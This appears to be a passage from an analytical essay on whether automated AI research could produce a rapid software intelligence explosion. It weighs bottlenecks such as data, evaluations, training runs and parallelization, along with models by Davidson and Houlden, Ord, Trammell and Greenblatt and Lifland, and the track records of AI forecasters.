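Good training environments are harder to make. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for AI companies, told Transformer that human expertise is the main limit (*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*). For example, environments that train models to resist malicious instructions need specialists in attacking AI systems, and there are few good ones to hire. He warned that anyone who tries to go too fast will "just produce slop". Expertise is a real limit today, but it would probably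 limit a fully automated laboratory less. To improve at AI research, such a laboratory mostly needs environments for AI research, and by then its own AIs are as good as the best experts in that subject. It may still need human experts to build environments for medicine or law.

Training data could be another bottleneck. In mathematics and coding, AI can generate huge numbers of problems, keep the answers that pass a check and train on those. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect synthetic data to ease the shortage in general. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the governance institute GovAI, told the publication Transformer that it can't supply everything, because much of what makes a good researcher or manager is unwritten and some of it depends on studies that nobody has done. Even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, he thinks it would take months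 to gather enough data for a first attempt at training, and that the attempt would fail. He expects such delays to lengthen the takeoff by several years.

Reed's TSMC example is about making chips, which a software intelligence explosion doesn't require. AI companies also have records of how their staff work, and a commenter on Newman's essay suggested that AI could acquire research taste from old research logs and staff interviews. Still, a few delays would be enough to matter. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow about three and a half months for AI to do the 19 years of human work needed to get from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one. A single six-month wait for data, if nothing useful could happen meanwhile, would stretch that to nine and a half months and cut the average multiplier from about 64 to 24.

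Tom Davidson, whose model of the feedback loop also gives a fast explosion some chance, expects AI to need much less data once it learns more efficiently. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo's cars needed vastly more practice. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the teenager already has about sixteen years of experience of the physical world. It does show that more efficient learning is possible, but not how soon AI researchers would discover it. Reed thinks an automated researcher would be worst at finding new paradigms.

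Evaluations could cause longer waits. Software can check a proof or a program, but judging medical advice or a chatbot's manner requires experts or users, who work at human speed. At a multiplier of 250, a two-week trial with users would take as long as research that takes humans nearly ten years. Newman doubted that any laboratory could quickly improve an ability it couldn't evaluate.

But the laboratory can continue without evaluating everything, because the feedback loop requires only that the next AI be better at AI research. Greenblatt notes that people who improve a model's creative writing don't have to be exceptional writers, and he thinks expertise outside machine learning and software rarely matters for building more capable AI, except perhaps in getting data from people. Slow evaluations and scarce experts are therefore more likely to delay the last milestone, superintelligence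 in every field, than the earlier ones. They could also delay the earlier ones if AI research itself can't be evaluated without long trials, which is the doubt raised earlier about messy tasks.

Some of the work is also physical. Another commenter on Newman's essay listed failed chips, loose cables and overheating servers, which technicians have to fix. But if the stock of hardware is fixed, the number of breakdowns depends on how many chips are running, not on how fast the AI thinks. Today's technicians could therefore keep up, although any experiment stopped by a breakdown would have to wait for them.

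None of this demonstrates a limit. In a July note on the economics of AI that improves AI, METR (2026) lists data among several bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fizzle out. METR did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Lambert's case from complexity and organisation

Nathan Lambert, who has helped train open language models, doubts that AI will soon take over the most important part of research. In *State of play of AI progress* (2025), published in his newsletter Interconnects, he read *AI 2027* as forecasting that AI research would go from 2 to 100 times its usual speed within a few years, and called this "very unlikely".

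His reason is that machine learning research is messy. Researchers explore data, develop intuitions and start large training runs on a hunch. AI learns by trial and error against narrow scores, so he expects it to be good at raising such scores and much worse at deciding what to try. For example, when his team trained a model called Tülu 3, a small set of synthetic instruction-following examples also improved its mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find that nobody could have reached by optimising a score. He also cited the common complaint that AI had made no discoveries despite all it had read. AI has since made some, most obviously in mathematics, but proofs are among the easiest research results to check.

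*Lossy self-improvement* (2026) is Lambert's fuller statement. He accepts that AI has become central to building AI and that engineering is being automated, but expects friction to keep progress closer to a straight line than to an exponential. He gives three sources of friction:

- AI can automate only a narrow part of research. It can lower a model's error on a test, but that doesn't always make the model more useful. Lambert puts over 90% of the difficulty of the later stages of training in the last 1 to 3% of performance, where a gain on one task can easily damage others.
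- Extra agents add less and less. A researcher gains a lot from three or four, and some people can use 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 tasks a day. Copies of similar models also tend to produce similar ideas.
- People in the organisation compete for computing power, and managers won't hand billions of dollars' worth of it to AI. Lambert thinks this affects the pace of progress only slightly, but makes a fully autonomous takeoff less likely.

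Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen argued that the more science learns about intelligence, the harder it gets to learn more, which he called the complexity brake. Growth in the difficulty of ideas is a reason to doubt that progress will accelerate, but not a reason to doubt that AI could make research many times faster than it would be without AI.

The second friction is also less of a disagreement than it looks, because Kokotajlo and Lifland already assume steeply diminishing returns to extra workers. And if AI could direct the research, it would no longer be limited by how many tasks a person can think of. Lambert expects AI to run into the same problem, but gives little evidence about how soon.

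The first friction matters most. A reader who expects a rapid software intelligence explosion replied to Lambert's 2025 essay that *AI 2027* already assumes much of what he says, since its higher multipliers require AI that is better than people at the messy work too. The reader thought AI could learn this work through training. A company could reward AI for ideas that turn out to improve small models, or train it to predict the results of experiments. It is uncertain whether judgement learned on small models would carry over to large ones.

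The reader argued that managers would have strong reason to give AI researchers plenty of computing power. The cost of running AI at a given level of performance was already falling 9- to 40-fold a year, depending on the task. If AI researchers made it fall much faster, they would save the company more computing power than they used. Lambert had used the same incentive to support his own side, arguing that if a little more research really brought extremely rapid progress, companies would put research ahead of serving customers. The reader agreed that this is evidence about the returns to research today, but thought the returns could be quite different after full automation.

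Lambert answered that they differed on more basic assumptions. He did not accept even the factor of 5 for automated coding, and he thought large gains in research speed come from computing power, not researchers' ability.

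## The case for a large acceleration that levels off

Some forecasters expect full automation to speed up AI research greatly, but only for a year or two and to a peak well below hundreds of times its recent pace. The most detailed forecast of this kind is *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, in which Davidson and Houlden simulate progress at a company whose AI has taken over all of the research. They replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. They assume that the company gets no more chips and that safety and legal checks don't delay the work.

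### Three inputs

Davidson and Houlden expect software progress to jump to between 2 and 32 times its 2020–2024 pace, with a median of 8. Most of the estimates they collected are higher. These include speedups of 10, 21 and 28, depending on the question, from the surveys behind Kokotajlo and Lifland's multiplier of 25, so the two forecasts share evidence and support each other less than they seem to. A simple formula gives 15 for thirty times as many researchers thinking thirty times as fast. The faster thinking multiplies progress by 30^0.5, or 5.5, because labour is only half of what research needs. The extra researchers multiply it by only 30^0.3, or 2.8, because they also duplicate each other's work. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median because they expect weaker AI systems to have already found many of the easy improvements.

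Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on r, the returns to research effort. Davidson and Houlden estimate that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, which implies about a 60% chance of further acceleration.

They also need a ceiling, since no algorithm will ever get expert performance out of a pocket calculator. They measure the distance to it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, of training efficiency. By a common estimate, a human brain performs about 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning. If the first AI to automate research takes 10^28 operations to train, it learns with a ten-thousandth of the brain's efficiency. Davidson and Houlden widen this gap to between 2 and 6 orders of magnitude, then list ways in which AI could learn more efficiently than people do:

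| Source of the gain | Guessed factor |
|---|---|
| Far more training data than a lifetime supplies | 10 to 100,000 |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 |
| Better data | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 |

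The largest factor comes from comparing the brain to a language model. The brain has about 10^14 connections but takes in perhaps a billion data points in 30 years, far fewer than a language model of that size would need for efficient training.

Together, the factors multiply to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude, but Davidson and Houlden lower the upper end to 10 because some gains may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and the brain gives a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they treat this as 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace. Software gains this large have no precedent, and the biggest measured improvement they cite is a hundredfold over three years.

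### One very fast year

The simulation repeats a single step. Software doubles, the clock moves forward by the current doubling time, and the model works out how long the next doubling will take:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(λ(1/r − 1))

It then lowers r by a fixed amount, chosen so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. The median λ is 0.3. A doubling of software is any improvement as useful as having twice as many AI workers. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software has recently doubled every three months, and an initial speedup of 8 cuts this to 11 days.

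With the median value for every input, the acceleration is mild. At first, each doubling takes about 97% as long as the one before. Once software has covered a sixth of the distance to the ceiling, r drops below 1 and progress starts to slow. Software improves fastest about five months in, at nearly 11 times its 2020–2024 pace. It doubles about 35 times in the first year, 11 times in the second and 4 times in the third, which is no faster than before automation.

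Those 35 doublings amount to almost nine years of software progress. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to computing power, so they would count this as a little over four years of AI progress. Their full simulation draws the inputs at random from the ranges above and gives the following probabilities:

| Result | Average speedup, all AI progress | Average speedup, software only | Probability |
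|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress in one year | 3 | 6 | about 60% |
| At least 10 years in one year | 10 | 20 | about 20% |
| At least 3 years in four months | 9 | 18 | about 40% |
| At least 10 years in four months | 30 | 60 | about 10% |

From these results, Davidson and Houlden conclude that AI progress could easily be more than 3 times as fast over a year and might be more than 10 times as fast, but won't be 30 times as fast without a major paradigm shift. The last claim is an assumption, because the ceiling in every simulation is at most 16 years of progress away, so 30 years of progress can't fit into one. The table shows that progress could still be 30 times as fast for a few months.

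In a variant that starts from today's AI and builds up the speedup over five years, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to about 30%. Davidson and Houlden think the chance is higher because this variant starts further from the ceiling and with a higher r.

These speedups are much smaller than Kokotajlo and Lifland's 250 and 2,000, but they are measured against a different baseline. Davidson and Houlden compare progress with its actual pace in 2020–2024, when ideas were easier to find. A progress multiplier compares AI with human researchers who face the same remaining ideas. In the median run, the first ten doublings take a little over three months, and by then software is improving about 10 times as fast as in 2020–2024. Those doublings have also, in effect, made the AI workforce 1,024 times as large. With λ at 0.3, this makes research another 8 times as fast as it would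 otherwise be, so the progress multiplier is 8 × 8, or 64. Humans alone would by then progress at about a sixth of their 2020–2024 pace.

At the end of the first year, the same arithmetic gives a multiplier above 10,000, while software improves only about 5 times as fast as in 2020–2024. It would be unwise to trust the formula that far, but it shows that someone could accept a multiplier of 2,000 and still believe that progress levels off.

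### How much of this is guesswork

Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation, but one reader thought it looked far more rigorous than it was. The reader asked why a better learning algorithm should be worth a factor of 3 to 30 rather than 3 million, since known physical limits hardly constrain the answer. Growth equations and thousands of random draws can't make up for inputs nobody knows, and people who see only the headline numbers may overestimate the evidence behind them.

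Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code, and that most of the paper is spent estimating its inputs in several ways. He conceded that the estimate of the ceiling was especially ungrounded and that the true uncertainty was wider than his ranges. But he argued that the paper did contain some evidence about the size of an explosion. The returns to research may already be too low to sustain one. Even if they are high enough now, r could easily fall below 1 before the gains reach ten orders of magnitude, which is more than many technologies have ever gained. He had also asked people with relevant expertise to guess at the possible gains, and he considered their guesses to be some evidence.

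Davidson also tested the effect of the ceiling by raising the limit on AI's gains over the brain from 10 orders of magnitude to 16. This raised the chance of ten years' progress in one year by about ten percentage points but hardly changed the chance of three years' progress. The reader's objection therefore weakens the 20% figure much more than the 60% one, which depends mainly on the initial speedup and r. The model also leaves out paradigm changes, for better or worse, so Davidson and Houlden expect it to underestimate the chances of both very large and very small explosions.

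The simulation begins only once AI can do everything. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a ceiling for the period before that, when people still have to do some of the tasks. If AI can do a share a of the tasks, then research capacity with unlimited computing power is

L / (1 − a)^(1/(1−σ)),

where L is the human workforce and σ, which must be below 1, measures how well extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. When σ is close to zero, this is Amdahl's law, and automating 90% of the tasks raises capacity at most tenfold. With σ at one half the limit is a hundredfold. With λ at 0.3, a hundredfold increase in research labour makes progress only about 4 times as fast.

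### A loop that takes time has no asymptote

The acceleration levels off in Davidson and Houlden's model because they include a ceiling. Ord gives another reason for it to level off, which is that each round of the loop takes time. An AI has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can start work on the next one. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. The standard growth equation leaves it out, because in that equation every tiny improvement speeds up research immediately.

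Suppose every round of the loop takes the same time T. By any date t, the loop has completed at most t/T rounds. Each round adds a finite amount to A, the quality of AI software, so A is finite at every date and its curve has no vertical asymptote, however fast the gains grow. For example, if A starts at 2 and each three-month round squares it, A is 65,536 after one year and a 78-digit number after two. The same argument works if rounds get shorter but never shorter than some minimum.

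An asymptote therefore requires rounds to shrink towards zero, and to do so fast enough. Let T_n be the length of round n and ΔA_n the amount that it adds. Ord's theorem is that A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

Σ T_n converges and Σ ΔA_n diverges to +∞.

Infinitely many rounds must fit into a finite time, and their gains must add up to more than any finite level. Ord calls the first requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes of motion, and the second the boundlessness condition. Both are necessary, because finitely many rounds can add only a finite amount, and infinitely many rounds don't help if their total gain approaches a limit. If both hold, the loop passes every finite level before the combined length of all the rounds has elapsed.

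Ord gives an example of each outcome. In a loop that meets both conditions, round n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. The rounds take about 100.6 years in total, but the gains add up to infinity, so A has an asymptote about a century away. In a loop that doesn't meet both conditions, round n takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, the first three rounds raise it to 2, then 8, then 2,048. The fourth finishes about a month after the end of year 2 and raises A past 10^600. But the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … has no limit, so infinitely many rounds would take infinitely long, and A has no asymptote.

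Over the first few years, the loop without an asymptote grows far more explosively than the other. Ord's theorem rules out a particular shape of curve under realistic conditions, but it doesn't rule out enormous speedups. A shrinking doubling time is also a poor sign of an approaching asymptote. In the squaring example, the doubling time halves with every round and approaches zero, even though the rounds never get shorter.

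### From human speed to machine speed

If there is a minimum generation time, and each round improves A by about the same percentage, Ord expects four phases:

- Human researchers do the work, and growth is exponential at human speed.
- AI takes over more of the work, so rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Growth is now super-exponential.
- Rounds can't get any shorter. Growth is exponential again, but at machine speed.
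- A approaches a ceiling, and the curve flattens.

The highest speedup in this scenario is the generation time under human research divided by the minimum generation time. Suppose a generation takes people 12 months, each later generation takes half as long as the one before, and none can take less than a month. The first four generations take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. The next would take about three weeks, but the minimum keeps it at a month. So after 22.5 months the company completes 12 generations a year, and progress stays 12 times as fast as under human research. Without the minimum, the curve would reach its asymptote at month 24.

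If each round took at least a week, the limit would be 52-fold. A 250-fold speedup would need rounds of about a day and a half, and a 2,000-fold speedup would need rounds of less than four and a half hours. The limit would be higher if later rounds also achieved more. If each machine-speed round brought twice as many doublings of A as a human one, the 12-fold limit would become 24-fold.

Ord doesn't estimate the minimum length of a loop. Some loops are already very short, since an AI can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but he expects these to run out of improvements quickly if the model stays the same. Better methods of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, take months to develop and use, and a successor to today's best chip-making machines would take decades. AI could shorten all of these loops, but he thinks it very unlikely that any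 could shrink to nothing. This is a judgement, though a safe one if the claim is only that some minimum exists. The size of the speedup depends on whether that minimum is a month or an hour, which can't be determined from an argument about asymptotes.

He also considers more kinds of ceiling than Davidson and Houlden's limit on efficiency. The best possible neural network might perform far worse than a different kind of algorithm on the same chips. Training data might contain too little about certain skills. A system might become too complex to improve. Progress could then stop far below the limits of intelligence, and different intelligence explosions could end at different levels.

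The same progress can also go to infinity on one measure and level off on another. Ord's example is the average time an AI works before it makes a mistake. If that time goes to infinity, the AI has become perfectly reliable at the tasks being measured, and its accuracy on them levels off at 100%. The AI could still be slow, wasteful or bad at everything else.

### The wait for training runs

A full training run is an obvious candidate for the minimum. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, estimates that a run for a leading model took about three months. Successive models were then coming out one to two years apart. If AI did all the other work instantly but the runs stayed the same length, new models would arrive only 4 to 8 times as often.

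Davidson's solution is to use some of the software gains to shorten training runs. An improvement that doubles training efficiency can produce a better model in the same time, or an equally good one in half the time. In his central case, software has to double about five times for the pace of software progress to double. Halving the length of training runs to keep up takes a sixth doubling. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling of its pace takes about 20% longer. The delay is proportionally larger in more extreme scenarios. If one software doubling would otherwise be enough to double the pace, the need to shorten training runs raises the requirement to two.

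This assumes that the company has been shortening its training runs all along. Davidson also modelled a company that automates research suddenly, just after a 100-day run, and then splits its computing power equally between research and retraining. In one typical case, software goes to infinity (which stands for whatever other limit comes first) in 5 months without retraining and in 16 months with it. If the initial run takes 30 days, the time with retraining falls to 10 months. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs have already become much shorter or the company can improve its AI a lot without retraining.

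Companies can already give a model better tools and prompts, fine-tune it, or make it cheaper to run without starting again from scratch. Ord's doubts about very short loops apply here, because nobody knows how far such improvements can go on an unchanged base model. Trading efficiency for speed works only if the company can split a shorter run across its chips well enough to finish it sooner. Davidson accepts that retraining could slow an explosion much more if that proves impossible.

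Other delays lengthen every round by about the same proportion and have no fixed minimum. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson discusses two that come from data. Once AI is better than the best people at research, nobody can supply examples for it to learn from, so it has to create better ones itself. And when it invents a new technique, it can't draw on millions of human-written explanations and programs, as it can with today's methods. If these problems make every round take 50% longer, an initial speedup of 8 falls to about 5, but each round is still shorter than the last by the same ratio. Davidson would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long. He is more worried that some algorithmic advances work only with growing amounts of training compute, which could halve r and "very plausibly block" the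 explosion.

### How many researchers can work at once

The speed of a loop also depends on how much of the work can happen at the same time. Trammell (2026) summarises his paper on this problem, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Trammell, head of economics at the research institute Epoch AI, starts from a difference between making things and discovering them. A company that doubles all its inputs can build a second factory and make twice as many goods, but a second research team that makes the same discovery as the first adds almost nothing.

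Standard models account for this by setting λ below 1. But in these models, each doubling of the workforce speeds up progress by the same factor, however large the workforce already is. Trammell considers this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. Better tools could shorten the process. For instance, an accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. He calls such tools parallelization technology. In his model, either researchers or this technology limits research, whichever is scarcer.

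The difference can be large even while every quantity is still finite. With λ at 0.3, a workforce a million times as large makes progress about 63 times as fast. If the company can use only a thousand times as many researchers productively, progress is at most about 8 times as fast.

The long-run outcome depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves. If it improves at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the standard result holds. If it improves more slowly than that supply grows but faster than the technological frontier advances, Trammell still finds an explosion, though a slower one. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely. This last case is much like Ord's machine-speed exponential, but the limit is on how many researchers can work together, and it can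 apply even if rounds have no minimum length.

Two features of AI research could produce such a limit. Training runs and other experiments contain steps that need the results of earlier steps, so extra chips let a company run more experiments but don't make any one of them finish sooner. A million AI researchers are also useful only if they can divide the work without duplicating it, learn from each other's results and combine what they find.

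Trammell describes several ways around these limits. Faster chips would shorten the experiments, although a software intelligence explosion would have to happen without them. Tools for coordinating teams of AI agents already exist, and AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people because they can start with identical knowledge and share all their code and results. He expects better coordination to bring a large one-time gain. Copies of today's AIs also tend to share the same biases, and a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than an Einstein and a Bohr. To address this, companies could train AIs to think differently from one another.

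The most important way around Trammell's limit may be to have better researchers instead of more of them. When a reader asked Davidson why his model counts smarter AI as more copies, he agreed that literal copies can't stay useful without limit. But most of the "copies" in the model stand for gains in ability, and he sees no similar reason for those to stop helping. He hoped that the two simplifications would roughly cancel out. If he is right, Trammell's limit matters most early on, when the workforce grows much faster than its members improve, and less once each AI is far better at research than the last.

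Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, but he objects that forecasts of when it will happen depend on a number that hardly anyone has tried to measure. He proposes measuring it by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and the same amount of time. Researchers could then see how many agents it takes before the extra ones mostly repeat each other's work, and how much that number rises with better coordination tools.

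## How much weight the sense of implausibility should carry

After withdrawing his argument from Amdahl's law, Newman still found the very high speedup factors hard to believe, but admitted that he had no strong evidence against them. Many readers of these forecasts are probably in the same position.

An intuition can be evidence even if nobody can state the reasons behind it, as long as it tends to be stronger when a claim is false. The feeling that a number is absurdly large is weak evidence by this standard, because it also depends on how strange the consequences would be. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, expects AI to automate AI research from end to end, yet he calls this a reluctant view that he doesn't know how to "wrap [his] head around". Evidently, people who believe the forecasts can have the feeling too. It deserves more weight if it comes from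 experience of what delays projects, which is roughly where Newman thought his came from.

### The slow company

Greenblatt answered Newman with a hypothetical AI company that has as much computing power as OpenAI but only 300 employees, who think and write code a hundred times more slowly. They are only as good as the median American machine learning researcher, which would put them near the bottom of a leading laboratory. Such a company would surely make much slower progress than OpenAI. Full automation is roughly the opposite change, so it should make progress much faster.

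In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland work this out with three imaginary companies. They represent faster thinking as extra time, since a researcher who thinks 50 times as fast does 50 years of thinking in one. To keep the total computing power equal, they give the companies with more time fewer chips.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
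|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality | None above today's median at a leading company | Today's mix | All at the level of the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large, so he expects a speedup of at least 10x there too, and his best guess is 20x.

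The argument has three premises:

- With the same computing power, researchers who are much slower, fewer and worse would make much less progress.
- Full automation changes speed, numbers and quality by at least as much in the other direction.
- Today's research workforce does not happen to sit near the point where more labour stops helping.

Few people would dispute that SlowCorp falls behind, and the size of the opposite change follows from what full automation means. People disagree about whether today's workforce is near a turning point.

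Even if all the premises hold, the argument supports a factor of about 20, which is close to Kokotajlo and Lifland's 25 for a superhuman AI researcher. It gives little support for factors of 250 or 2,000, which require AI far better than the best people, because Greenblatt and Lifland deliberately kept their companies within the range of human ability.

Greenblatt gives an example for larger factors in a comment on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. If someone made a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians and ran them all at 1,000 times human speed, he would expect pure mathematics to progress more than 1,000 times as fast. This is another intuition, but it suggests that a factor of 1,000 isn't absurd in itself, and that doubts about speeding up AI research that much should be about what it needs besides thought.

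### Where the symmetry could break

Greenblatt and Lifland compare the problem to growing wheat. A farm with a hundredth of the water would grow far less wheat, but a farm with a hundred times the water would hardly grow more, because it would run out of land. Similarly, SlowCorp's failure would show that research needs labour, but not that it could use much more.

The difference depends on how the inputs combine. Under Redwood Research's rough formula, a hundredfold change in labour changes progress by a factor of about 12.6 in either direction. Progress could instead be the harmonic mean of labour and compute, an average that stays close to the smaller number. Then a hundredth of the labour makes progress 50 times slower, but a hundred times the labour makes it only twice as fast. The slow company does terribly under both formulas, so being certain that it would do terribly doesn't help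 someone tell which formula is right.

Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that research is so finely balanced. The field's computing power grew more than ten-million-fold in the 12 years after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, and extra chips never stopped helping. They also argue that companies can't hire people who think much faster, so there is no reason to expect human abilities to be at the ideal level for today's chips. In the discussion of *Slow corporations*, a commenter replied that the scarce input might be experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Those runs grew along with the supply of chips, so the number of such experiments may have changed much less than computing power did. Greenblatt said he did not understand this view well enough to answer it fully.

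Other differences make SlowCorp's handicap larger than AutomatedCorp's advantage. People need time to get started, so they get less than a fiftieth of a year's work done in a week. Losing the few best researchers may also slow research more than making everyone else a top researcher speeds it up. Greenblatt and Lifland do correct for crowding, by making SlowCorp's workforce only 5 times smaller but AutomatedCorp's 50 times larger. They assume that the first change slows research by a factor of 5^0.7 and the second speeds it up by a factor of 50^0.3, both a little over 3.

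Another commenter pointed out that SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for every researcher, and that nobody today would know how to use that many. AI companies have organised their work around the present ratio of people to chips. If the field had always had few researchers and many chips, it would have automated far more of its experiments long ago, and SlowCorp would do much better. Part of SlowCorp's imagined failure therefore comes from the shock of a sudden change, and a sudden change in the other direction would not bring an equivalent benefit. The commenter tried to imagine a SlowCorp that had always had its constraints, and had no intuition about how it would do.

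Some inputs that are plentiful for slow researchers would be scarce for fast ones. If a part takes a week to arrive, someone who thinks 50 times as fast waits almost a year of their own time. A third commenter listed network speeds, limits on how fast websites let anyone copy data, and the shipping of components, and said these would all seem 50 times worse to AutomatedCorp. Greenblatt replied that a company that prepared in advance could probably freeze all of these for a year without losing much. That may be true of a company that makes one year's progress in that year, but AutomatedCorp would have to make 20 years' progress on one year's deliveries, and a company with a multiplier of 250 would have to make 250 years' progress on them.

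In their best reply, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people, have only mediocre researchers, and own as much computing power as we do. These aliens could raise all the same general doubts about a company staffed by humans that people raise about AutomatedCorp. If we are right about SlowCorp, the aliens would be wrong. So unless we know something specific about our own position, we have no reason to think that the returns to labour run out just above our level.

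This is a good answer to a bare feeling of implausibility, because the aliens would have the same feeling. The answer gets weaker as the claimed speedup grows. Greenblatt and Lifland accept that there are limits somewhere, and a 2,000-fold speedup has to get past every limit that a 20-fold one does, plus any between 20 and 2,000.

### Small obstacles and large factors

Newman told Greenblatt that his doubts came largely from factors he couldn't name, and that they were strongest for very large speedups.

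Suppose that a forecast overlooks something that takes up ten hours of a 2,000-hour working year, and that AI can't make it any faster. Everything else speeds up exactly as the forecast claims. By the arithmetic of Amdahl's law, the overall speedups are:

| Speedup claimed | Speedup with ten overlooked hours a year |
|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9 |
| 25 | 22 |
| 250 | 111 |
| 2,000 | 182 |

The same oversight hardly changes the forecast of 5 but cuts the forecast of 2,000 by more than 90%. Forecasters would have to overlook a quarter of the work, which is hard to do, for a 5-fold speedup to be halved, whereas overlooking one hour of work a year is enough to halve a 2,000-fold speedup.

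Someone could easily overlook ten hours. Newman knew of no public attempt to list everything that goes into a new model. One reader of his original essay listed algorithmic research, engineering, data, safety testing, product work and physical infrastructure, and asked what was missing. The reader suspected the infrastructure was messier than it looked. Lifland had once tried to think through all the subtasks, but felt he learned more by thinking at a higher level.

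By definition, a superhuman AI researcher can do any human work that people have overlooked. An overlooked obstacle must therefore be something that labour doesn't remove, such as a wait for another company or a physical process. Newman's example was the delay between having an AI that can do all the work and getting the whole organisation to use it. He claimed only that people can easily miss such things, not that this delay would matter much at an AI company.

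A capable AI would look for ways around these delays. Another reader asked Newman to imagine evolution objecting that humans could never build flying machines far heavier than any bird within a thousand years, since evolution takes millions. People did it by ignoring methods that take millions of years. Likewise, AI researchers could use only methods that don't need months of experiments, such as training very small models very quickly. Newman answered that the AIs in question are not yet superintelligent, and that present systems have many gaps and were nowhere near able to plan around them. The reader thought this applied to the superhuman coder and its factor of 5, but not to the later milestones.

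Known obstacles do seem to have workarounds. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines limited experiment compute and long training runs, and finds plausible workarounds for both, chiefly better algorithms that reduce the compute needed for experiments and training. But a workaround has to remove nearly all of the delay for the largest speedups to be possible. If AI could avoid half of the ten overlooked hours, the speedup in the last row would rise only from 182 to 333. AI would have to avoid nine of those hours for the speedup to reach 1,000.

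Unknown factors could also help, since AI may discover shortcuts that nobody has thought of. But these shortcuts don't balance out unexpected delays, because a shortcut in one activity saves at most the time that activity would have taken, while a delay can be many times longer than all the rest of the work.

### Two track records

One of the *AI 2027* forecasters agreed that Newman's appeal to Hofstadter's law was a reasonable criticism to the extent that their method resembles planning. The law describes what psychologists call the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate how long their own projects will take even when they know that earlier ones ran late. But as Greenblatt pointed out, difficulties that slow humans and AI equally don't change the multiplier; only delays that affect AI more would reduce it.

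But people also have a record of underestimating AI. Another *AI 2027* forecaster expected artificial general intelligence around 2060, and three years later he expected it around 2031. Applying Hofstadter's law to his earlier forecast would have made it worse by pushing the date even later.

Forecasters have also overestimated some kinds of progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of publications. Across all questions, they showed no bias. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a review of a 2022 tournament, found that forecasters had been too optimistic about green technology. Experts had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in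 2024, but it cost $7.50. They had also expected machines to capture 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines captured.

People have tended to underestimate how well AI does on tests, but test performance is only indirectly related to how much AI speeds up research. The record on research speedups is short, and so far forecasters have overestimated them. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts overall progress at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, but progress on the speedup of AI research at only 17%. In a comment on Newman's newsletter, Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo explained that the forecasters scored low mainly because they had overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025, and that the speedup then grew about as quickly as they had expected. The AI Futures Project still considers its estimates of the speedup very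 uncertain. The error in the starting point is a reason to distrust intuitive estimates of research speedups, including the surveys behind the larger multipliers, but it isn't evidence that growth will stall.

### Past speedups in research

The forecasts would be easier to believe if whole research fields had sped up by large factors before. Many single steps in research have sped up enormously, with much smaller effects on the field as a whole. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) gives several examples. Jones's computer takes a minute to invert a large matrix for a regression, which would take him a lifetime by hand. That is a speedup in the millions, but economists don't understand the economy millions of times faster. Telescopes and microscopes improved on human eyesight by huge factors, with similarly limited effects on the pace of their fields. AlphaFold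 made it vastly quicker to predict the shape of a protein, but that is one step in designing a drug, and the rest still takes years. In particle physics, computers took over essential calculations, yet people still do a large share of the research, partly because new tools create new work.

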